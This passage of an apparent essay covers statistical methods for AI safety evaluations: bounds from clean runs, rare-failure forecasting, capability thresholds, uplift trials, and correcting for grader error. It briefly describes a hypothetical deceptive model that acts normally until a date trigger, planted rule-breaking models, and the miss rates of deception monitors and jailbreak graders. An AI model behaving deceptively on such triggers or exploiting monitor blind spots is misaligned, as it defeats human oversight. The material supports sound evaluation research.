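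Evaluators are tempted to keep testing when power is low. Suppose they see one violation in 598 runs, extend the test to about 950, and accept the model if it has no more. One violation in 950 runs would meet the 5% standard if they had planned for 950 from the start. But a model at the 0.5% threshold now has two opportunities to pass, so its chance of passing rises to nearly 8%.

Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, in which evaluators fix a threshold rate and a lower, acceptable rate, and update a running score after every trial. A clean run raises the score slightly and a violation lowers it a lot. The test ends when the score reaches either an upper limit, where the evaluators claim absence, or a lower limit, where they give up the claim. With a threshold of 0.5%, an acceptable rate of 0.1% and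 the same error rates as the 1,260-run plan, a model with no violations would pass after about 710 runs. A violation would add about 400 runs, unless it ended the test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

Testing for many capabilities also raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model on at least one of them. If a model sits exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, at least one test will wrongly clear it 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. With ten, each test is allowed only a 0.5% chance of wrongly clearing the model, and ruling out a rate of 0.5% takes 1,058 clean trials per capability instead of 598. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the Simes correction, which ranks the results by strength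 and is less strict when several are strong.

Developers need a correction for multiple tests if they publish ten separate findings and want readers to rely on all of them. They don't need it if they are making a single decision and will release the model only if all ten tests are clean, because a model at or above the threshold for even one capability would then have at most a 5% chance of release.

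Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims implied. The models may still be harmless, but the tests were too small to support the conclusions people drew from them.

### How far a clean result should move a reader

An upper bound is a limit on the rate, but a reader may also want to know how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur answers with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Suppose that a model's rate of harmful responses is either an elevated rate, *p*, or half of it. A set of *n* clean responses multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

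[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The table converts the results into multipliers for the odds.

| Elevated rate | Multiplier after no harmful responses | Multiplier after one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

If the dangerous rate is 1%, a clean result is strong evidence of safety and cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to about a fourteenth of their previous value. Even one harmful response favours the safer hypothesis, because a model with a 1% rate would have given about five. If the dangerous rate is 0.01%, a clean result barely changes the odds, while one harmful response nearly doubles them. The two results are equally strong evidence when the dangerous rate is 0.13%. Kaur therefore rejects the view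 that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. They can be quite informative about common failures but provide very little evidence about rare ones.

The rate below which a clean result stops being useful depends on the size of the test. A clean result in *n* independent trials halves the odds of an elevated rate only if that rate is at least about 1.4/*n*, which is 0.27% for 520 prompts and 0.23% for the 600 runs of the invented test. Even a clean result in 100,000 trials, which Kaur takes as a practical limit, could not halve the odds if the elevated rate were below about 1 in 72,000.

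| Aim of the test | Prompts needed at 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Give a model with the elevated rate less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur bases the choice of row on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who thinks the two hypotheses equally likely, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs to cut the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 100.

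These figures come from comparing the elevated rate with half that rate, and two rates that close are hard to tell apart. If the alternative is instead a model that never gives harmful responses, 520 prompts with no harmful responses multiply the odds of a 0.1% rate by 0.59 rather than 0.77. This roughly halves the number of prompts needed, but it helps little with failures that occur once in 100,000 responses.

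A more sensitive test helps much more. Kaur extends the formula to any procedure for provoking bad behaviour, such as a campaign by an expert who adapts each prompt to the previous answers. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of their previous value. Matching that with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean responses if the elevated rate is 0.1%. The reduction factor is (1 − *s*)/*c*, where the sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* are both 90% here. The developer can claim this reduction only after measuring both on models with known properties. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

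### From 600 runs to a million uses

A rate that seems low in a test can mean many violations in use. If a million user tasks each offered the shortcut, a rate at the 0.5% bound would produce 5,000 violations and a rate at the 1.4% bound would produce 14,000. The evaluators put a shortcut in every scenario, but ordinary work may rarely contain one. If 1% of those million tasks did, the totals would be 50 and 140. A developer needs to know that share, perhaps from usage records, to estimate the number of violations from the bound.

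Even then, the calculation assumes that real opportunities resemble the test scenarios. Kaur notes that without some assumption like this, a result of zero places no limit on the rate in use. In two common sets of harmful prompts, the prompts were at least three times as similar to each other as to a sample of 9,089 real queries. That sample represents ordinary use, so the prompts may still resemble what attackers send.

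A developer would need about three million independent runs without a failure to show, by counting alone, that the failure happens less than once in a million uses. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives an example of what fewer runs could miss. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) might fail thousands of times in testing and then work after a million attempts by the public.

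*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful output a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these rare harmful responses may be grading errors. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one.

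Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting, and can estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to alter the model and read its probabilities, which usually only the developer has. Small changes in the wording of a request also changed the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the rate for another.

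### Forecasting rare behaviour from the worst cases in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) accounts for variation between prompts by estimating each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has never produced the behaviour may still have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method uses only those to project how much the highest probability rises as the number of prompts grows.

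Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, gives reason to expect the highest scores to follow a Gumbel tail, in which the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

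As an invented example with two points instead of ten, suppose that the top 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

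To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They made forecasts from as few as 100 prompts and checked them against up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

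The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so it does not account for attackers who adapt to the model. It also assumes that the test is large enough to have reached the straight part of the tail. Because the line is fitted to ten points, a few unusual prompts can tilt it. The published forecasts have no margins of error. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on at most a thousandfold increase in prompts. They expect the line to hold for billions of prompts but have not tested that.

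The developer cannot apply this method to its 600 clean runs, because every scenario has an observed rate of 0 in 10 and the score for a probability of zero is minus infinity. Jones and colleagues had the same problem when they estimated probabilities by repeated sampling. They took 100 responses per prompt, and 500 if fewer than ten prompts had produced the behaviour. To use the method, the developer would have to run its scenarios many more times, or estimate the small probabilities with a technique such as importance sampling.

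Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, offer another way to estimate the rates of rare failures. They blend a model with a less safe version of itself, measure how often blends of different strengths comply with a harmful request, and extend the straight-line trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than simple counting to identify the requests that could produce rare failures. The developer in the running example might be able to use a planted model as the less safe version. But Pernice and Aranguri observed the trend in only one model, and it may not hold for others. They also point out that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect differences between prompts more than the range of a model's behaviour in one situation. A developer that wants to forecast violations across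 many kinds of office task needs to know about both kinds of variation.

All these forecasts depend on the failure already having a small, measurable probability during testing. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing such a model in 2026 could produce any number of clean runs, with no rising trend to extrapolate. Hilton argues that researchers will need methods that examine a model's internal workings to estimate such risks.

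## Comparing a score with a danger threshold

In a test for forbidden shortcuts, the developer hopes to count no violations. Many dangerous-capability tests instead produce a score, which the developer compares with a threshold such as the average score of human experts. A false negative occurs when a model's true ability is above the threshold but the developer reports it as below. Models just above the threshold are the easiest to miss, and short tests often miss them.

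### Thirty-eight tasks out of fifty

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve at least 80% of tasks of a certain kind. The model solves 38 of 50, or 76%, and the developer reports that it is below the threshold. For a score *s* on *n* independent tasks, the usual formula for the one-sided 95% upper bound is

*s* + 1.645 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

Here the bound is about 86%, so the result does not show that the model is below the threshold. At the same score, the developer would need about 310 tasks to lower the bound to 80%.

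A model that can really solve 82% of such tasks has a 28% chance of solving 39 or fewer out of 50, so a developer who looks only at the score would miss it 28% of the time. If the developer had set the threshold at "more than 80%" instead of "at least 80%", a score of 40 would also fall short of the threshold, and the developer would miss the model 41% of the time.

A stricter rule clears the model only if the upper bound is below 80%. On a 50-task test, this means the model must solve no more than 34 tasks.

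| True success rate | Chance of passing if only the score must be below 80% | Chance of passing if the upper bound must be below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 76% | 68% | 12% |
| 82% | 28% | 1% |
| 85% | 12% | 0.2% |

The stricter rule rarely misses a dangerous model, but it fails a model with a true rate of 76% seven times out of eight. More tasks would help, but the developer should plan for more than 310. With 310 tasks, this model would have only an even chance of passing, because it would score above 76% about half the time. The developer needs about 650 tasks to give it an 80% chance.

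### These questions or all questions like them

The calculation above treats the 50 tasks as a sample from a larger set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things a score can estimate: benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all questions like them.

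If the developer runs each of the 50 tasks many times, and the model always solves the same 38 and fails the other 12, its benchmark accuracy is 76% with almost no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is as uncertain as before, because a different set of 50 tasks might have included more that it could solve. Someone planning an attack isn't limited to the developer's 50 tasks, so a claim about danger needs the interval for generalized accuracy. The narrower interval for benchmark accuracy is suited to questions about the test itself, such as whether an update changed the model's score.

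Keller and colleagues compared methods on results from 22 AI models and three common benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Running each question several times can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model, can narrow them further if its assumptions hold. Two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

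How much repeated runs help depends on the test. A group of the 22 models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. Compared with the logic problems, their answers to each table problem were more consistent across runs, but their success varied more from one problem to another. New questions would therefore do more to make the table score precise, while repeated runs would do more for the logic score.

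Agent tasks may resemble the problems in the table. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If its success rates on that last third were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, differences between tasks would account for 78% of the variance. Even repeating every task an unlimited number of times would then narrow the interval by only about 12%.

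AI developers began to take such questions seriously only recently. In November 2024, Miller complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the industry highlighted the highest score without checking whether its lead was more than chance. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, proposed reporting a standard error with every score and correcting it when questions come in groups. On one reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error, so the test was only as informative as one with about 1,000 unrelated questions.

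Reporting intervals has since become routine for some scores. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98 on an index of general capability, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. But Anthropic's thresholds for flagging notable biology results still apply to the score or average itself. For example, it flags a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks, with no allowance for sampling error.

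### Intervals for short tests

Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation fails when there are few tasks or the score is near 0% or 100%. Two alternatives are the exact method, which gave the interval for the planted models' miss rate, and the Wilson method, which calculates the sampling error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed score.

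| Result | Usual formula | Wilson upper bound | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 of 50 | 85.9% | 84.4% | 85.5% |
| 18 of 20 | 101.0% | 96.6% | 98.2% |

The methods nearly agree for 38 of 50. For 18 of 20, the usual formula gives a rate above 100%, and the Wilson bound is too low. A model with a true rate of 96.6% would score 18 or fewer about 14% of the time, so the Wilson method would understate its ability more often than the intended 5%. Statisticians often prefer Wilson intervals because exact ones tend to be wider than necessary. I would use the exact bound for a negative finding because its errors are on the cautious side. The exact bound still assumes that tasks are independent, so groups of related tasks need a correction like the one for repeated scenarios.

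### Uncertainty in the threshold itself

So far we have treated the 80% threshold as fixed. In practice, a small group of people often chooses such a threshold, and a different group would have chosen a different one.

Suppose the threshold is the average score of five experts whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The 95% interval for the average of all such experts then runs from about 68% to 92%. The model that scored 76% is 4 points below the five experts, but at the upper bound on the difference, it is about 9 points above experts in general. Even with unlimited tasks, the model could still be 5 or 6 points above them because of the uncertainty about the experts, so the developer would have to test more experts. It should also give them the same tasks as the model, so that it can compare results task by task and an unusually hard set of tasks affects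 both scores.

Anthropic has a larger comparison group for one of its biology tests, in which a model studies data on RNA sequences and designs new ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic uses two thresholds, the 75th percentile of these people's scores and their best score.

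The first line is imprecise even with 57 people. If they were a random sample, the 75th percentile of the population they came from could lie anywhere between their 36th and 50th scores, counting from the lowest. The second line is the best score, which tends to rise with the number of people tested. If Dyno had tested 500 people, the line would probably be higher and fewer models would cross it, although the danger from any given model would be the same.

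Uncertainty about a danger threshold matters less when a model's score is far from it. On a test of virology questions with images, the experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so no plausible error in the experts' average would put the model below them.

### Time horizons and tests that models outgrow

METR uses human performance as a scale rather than a single cutoff. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

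The human times are also estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four people attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had too few usable attempts and relied on an expert's estimate.

In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 24 hours, the point estimate would have been half the threshold and the upper limit nearly three times the threshold. Cotra (2026), of METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the tests had become almost too easy for the model. Only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time. A model's failures limit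 the estimate from above, and there were few left to observe, so the interval extends much further upwards than downwards. A test that is almost too easy for a model is therefore especially poor support for a finding that the model is below a danger threshold.

The choice of statistical method also begins to matter more. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had raised recent time horizon estimates by up to a quarter but affected older ones less. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

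In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the human times treated as uncertain, which widened the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so METR's data are better evidence about the speed of progress than about whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold.

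Nguyen and Fithian found another problem with setting a threshold on this scale. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. A small improvement could therefore move a model's horizon from 4 minutes to past a 15-minute threshold, while the same improvement would lengthen a horizon of several hours by a much smaller proportion.

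METR responded by writing harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities in AI research were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that were more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Open-ended tasks are harder for models to outgrow, but they replace an automatic score with human judgement, which has its own error rate.

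Anthropic has largely stopped using automated tests for its threshold on AI research. Recent models beat the best human results on many of them, so it did not run them for Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on its staff's experience with the model and on whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. In September it concluded that neither suggested the threshold had been crossed. Two months later, according to Newsroom America, a METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That doesn't prove the September judgement wrong, but an estimate equal to the threshold cannot support a claim that Anthropic is below it.

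### Trials of whether a model helps people

Some thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help. Evaluators test this with an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend three groups: the AI model alone, people using the model, and people with ordinary tools such as web search. They measure uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it.

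Vaccaro and colleagues base their statistical advice on the consequences of a false negative. They say researchers should decide before the trial on the smallest uplift that would worry them, such as a fivefold increase, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Researchers in many fields accept 80%. Vaccaro and colleagues consider most existing uplift studies too small.

The size of the trial depends largely on the choice of smallest worrying effect. If 10% of people succeed at a task without the model, a trial needs about 28 people per group to detect a fivefold increase, to 50%. Detecting a doubling, to 20%, takes about 325 per group, so a developer who recruits 28 per group can't claim that the model makes no difference.

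Suppose the trial runs with 28 people per group, and 3 succeed without the model and 6 with it. The observed uplift is twofold, with a 90% interval from about 0.7 to 5.9, so the result does not rule out even the fivefold increase the trial was designed to detect. Because the difference is not statistically significant, a developer might still report that the model provided "no significant uplift".

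Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend equivalence tests for results that are not significant. Like Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for absence, an equivalence test starts from the worst case, here that the true effect lies outside limits set in advance. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one for an effect that is too large and one for an effect that is too small. Both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% interval lies inside the limits. Only the upper limit matters for a safety claim, since a model that makes attackers less competent is not a concern. The invented trial fails because 5.9 is above the upper limit of 5.

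The model would have passed if the threshold had been set on the difference in success rates instead of their ratio. The success rate rose by 11 percentage points, with an upper bound of about 27, well short of the 40-point rise from 10% to 50%. The ratio is less certain because it divides by a baseline of only three successes. If nobody in the first group had succeeded, a single success in the second would have made the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning of a new capability, but in a small trial it may result from one participant's luck. Researchers should choose which measure to compare with the threshold before the trial, and publish both the difference and the ratio.

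Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks. This applies to tests that start by assuming no effect. In an equivalence test, a strict correction makes it harder to clear a model.

The comparison group can also hide an effect. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design measures how much a new model improves on an old one. If three successive models each brought a 1.8-fold gain, a developer using this design to look for a fivefold uplift would find each gain well below the threshold, although together they would multiply to 5.8.

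### A safety margin or a presumption of danger

A developer that cannot show that a model is below a threshold has two ways to avoid a false negative. It can start acting at a set margin below the threshold, or it can treat the model as having crossed the threshold until evidence shows otherwise.

The rule based on the upper bound sets a margin below the threshold that shrinks as the number of tasks grows. For a threshold of 80%, the highest passing score is 68% on 50 tasks, about 76% on 310 and about 78% on 1,000. Unlike a rule based on the score alone, this gives developers a reason to run longer tests, because a harmless model passes a longer test more easily. But this margin covers only sampling error. It should be wider if the threshold comes from a few experts or if the model may improve after the test, for example with better tools from users. Nobody has a formula for those additions,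 so the developer should choose the margin before seeing the score.

Anthropic takes the second approach to its lower biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed this threshold. It has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having done so, and it gives Mythos 5.1 the corresponding protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. This approach is useful when a score is close to a cutoff. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.87 and 0.81 on the two long virology tasks, where the cutoff was 0.80. The 0.01 gap could easily be chance, but the decision to apply the protections doesn't depend on it.

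Because the protections are in place either way, a false negative on this threshold can no longer lead to an unprotected release. However, the classifiers block some requests from legitimate users, and readers may learn less about what the model can do, since Anthropic notes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the protections are already in place. Readers could also mistake a precaution for a finding, because the card's summary presents CB-1 capability as a judgement, while the detailed results support only the view that the model "may cross" the threshold.

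Presuming danger is practical only if the developer has protections it is willing to apply. At the higher threshold, CB-2, Anthropic concluded despite its uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it. The model had passed the 75th-percentile line on the RNA task and the line on a second test, predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. Anthropic regards such scores as necessary but not sufficient evidence of the capability, and gave more weight to experts' reports that the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Those reports may well be right, but they have no upper bound, and nobody has measured how often such a panel would fail to recognise a model that had crossed the threshold. Anthropic restricted the model's biology capabilities anyway, which gives some protection against that error.

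## Correcting for graders' mistakes

The 1.4% bound in the invented test covers only violations that the grader would flag, so the limit on actual violations is higher. To work out how much higher, evaluators measure the grader's error rates on a labelled sample, a set of outputs whose correct verdicts they know.

### From flags to violations

Suppose a model violates its permissions in a share *t* of runs. The grader has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, both measured on single runs. Its flags include the violations it catches and the clean runs it wrongly flags, so the share of runs it flags is, on average,

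*f* = *st* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *t*).

Solving for the true rate gives

*t* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

Take a grader that flags 30 of 600 runs, or 5%, and catches 90% of violations. The estimate depends heavily on its specificity.

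| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 4.5% |
| 98% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 0% |
| 94% | −1.2% |

When violations are rare, nearly all runs are clean, so many of the flags are false positives even when the false positive rate is low. Sensitivity matters less. At 98% specificity, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the estimated violation rate only from 3.4% to 3.8%.

### The bound after correction

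If the grader flags nothing, there are no false alarms to subtract. The cautious assumption is perfect specificity, which makes the model's rate of flagged violations *st*. With 600 runs, the upper limit on that rate is 1.4%, so the upper limit on *t* is 1.4% divided by the sensitivity, *s*.

To measure the sensitivity, the developer collects 50 runs that are known to contain a violation, such as runs of the planted models in which the file logs show forbidden access. The grader flags 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90% with a 95% interval from about 78% to 97%. Dividing the bound of 1.39% by 0.90 raises it to about 1.5%, or to about 1.8% if the sensitivity is at the low end of its interval.

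The 1.8% figure allows for uncertainty in both samples. If the true rate were higher, the developer's combined result would have been unlikely whatever the grader's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of at least 78%, the chance of 600 runs without a flag would have been below 5%. If the sensitivity were lower, the grader would have had less than a 2.5% chance of catching 45 or more of the 50 violations.

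This 90% is the grader's sensitivity to a violation in a single run. The 85% from the planted models is the whole test's sensitivity to a misbehaving model, and it already includes the grader's misses. Dividing the bound by both would count those misses twice.

### Where the correction fails

A negative estimate can arise by chance when the true rate is close to zero, and evaluators usually report it as zero. A strongly negative estimate means the error rates do not fit the data. In its system card for GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI reported that a monitor reading the model's chain of thought flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses to typical user conversations. On a separate internal dataset, the monitor had a recall (sensitivity) of 84% and a precision of 81%, meaning 81% of its flags were correct.

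Precision depends on how common deception was in that dataset. If half the conversations were deceptive, the two figures imply that the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. The correction then gives an impossible deception rate of −27%. So either fewer than about one in ten conversations in the dataset were deceptive, or the monitor raised far fewer false alarms on typical conversations than on the dataset. A reader can't correct the 2.1% without knowing which of these is true.

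The formula also becomes unstable when *s* + *c* − 1 (Youden's index) is close to zero, which happens when a grader flags clean runs about as often as it flags violations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists as one of the correction's assumptions that the grader does better than random guessing.

A grader's error rates on one kind of material may be wrong for another. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a grader's verdicts with a person's on AI agents' responses, written with and without access to stored memories. The grader wrongly flagged as unsafe 35 of 772 safe responses written without memories, but 112 of 678 written with them. It flagged 34% of responses written with memories, while the person judged 21% unsafe. Correcting the 34% with the error rates from responses written without memories lowers it only to 32%.

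Borrowed error rates can even reverse a comparison between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one set of error rates to both models widened the false gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader's Youden's index was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. A developer who claims that a new model misbehaves less than its predecessor should therefore measure the grader's errors on both.

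When a grader flags nothing, the formula always gives an estimate of zero or less. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that took orders for a coffee brand. The agent's automated quality check failed none of 100 conversations, although a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects in them. The language model behind the check noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the software failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Evaluators should therefore measure the sensitivity of the final verdict they publish.

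Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero from such a check cannot put an upper bound on the true rate without independent human data. I agree, but that data can be a measurement of the check's sensitivity, as in the invented test. Their check caught 0 of 23 defects, so its sensitivity could be zero and the result gives no upper bound. A grader that caught 45 of 50 violations does support an upper bound.

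### Building the labelled sample

Many developers and researchers validate a grader by reporting how often it agrees with people. In *DailySafe* (2026), a test of safety in everyday conversations, the grader matched the human safety verdict on 269 of 300 conversations. If 30 of those conversations had been unsafe, a grader that called every conversation safe would have matched 270. The agreement rate also doesn't distinguish missed violations from false alarms. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of the four graders missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while the fourth did the reverse.

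The labelled sample must include outputs that the grader passed, because any unsafe outputs it missed will be among them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people checked 100 responses that a grader had flagged as unsafe and 100 that it had passed. They disagreed with one of the flags and 13 of the passes. If they had checked only the flagged responses, the grader would have looked 99% accurate.

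The grader's miss rate could be much higher on the whole test than in the balanced sample, though. In the sample, it missed 13 of the 112 unsafe responses, or 12%. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 responses and 13% of the rest were unsafe, it would catch about 50 unsafe responses and miss about 124, a miss rate of 71%. Evaluators who sample flagged and unflagged outputs separately must weight each group by its share of the whole test. The paper describes its reported rates as mild underestimates, but the underestimate may be larger for any model whose responses the grader seldom flagged.

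Random sampling finds few violations when they are rare. At a rate of 0.5%, people would have to read about 10,000 runs to collect 50 violations. The developer in the example therefore takes violations from planted models, although the new model's violations may look different. Reading a random sample of the new model's runs is a useful additional check, but 100 clean runs would only put an upper bound of about 3% on its violation rate.

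Fifty known violations are enough for the invented test, because a larger sample would hardly lower the bound if the grader's observed sensitivity stayed at 90%.

| Violations caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | Bound at the low end |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% | 2.5% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% | 1.8% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% | 1.7% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% | 1.6% |

The best use of labels is different when the grader has flagged some runs. For a fixed total, Lee and colleagues recommend labelling clean runs and violations in the ratio

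(1/*f* − 1) × √((1 − *c*)/(1 − *s*)).

If the grader flags 5% of runs and has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the ratio is about 8.5 clean runs to each violation. To calculate it, evaluators can roughly estimate the grader's error rates from a pilot sample of about ten clean runs and ten violations.

### When the people disagree

Human labels contain mistakes too. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people judged whether AI agents had behaved safely, and they agreed on only 128 of 160 records. When Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations independently, one reported 15 defects and the other reported nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had overlooked a real defect.

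One remedy is to re-examine the responses on which the grader and human labellers disagree. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Security Leaderboard* for an automated grader that decides whether a jailbreak has produced a usable harmful answer. Five experts labelled 600 responses and disagreed with the grader on 84. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 without seeing the grader's verdict, the original label or the direction of the disagreement.

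| | First labels | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the grader missed | 74 of 260 (28.5%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |
| Harmless responses it flagged | 10 of 340 (2.9%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |

The reviewers confirmed 58 of the 74 apparent misses and decided that the other 16 were not jailbreaks. The final miss rate still varied from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology, so correcting the biology results with the overall rate would leave them too low.

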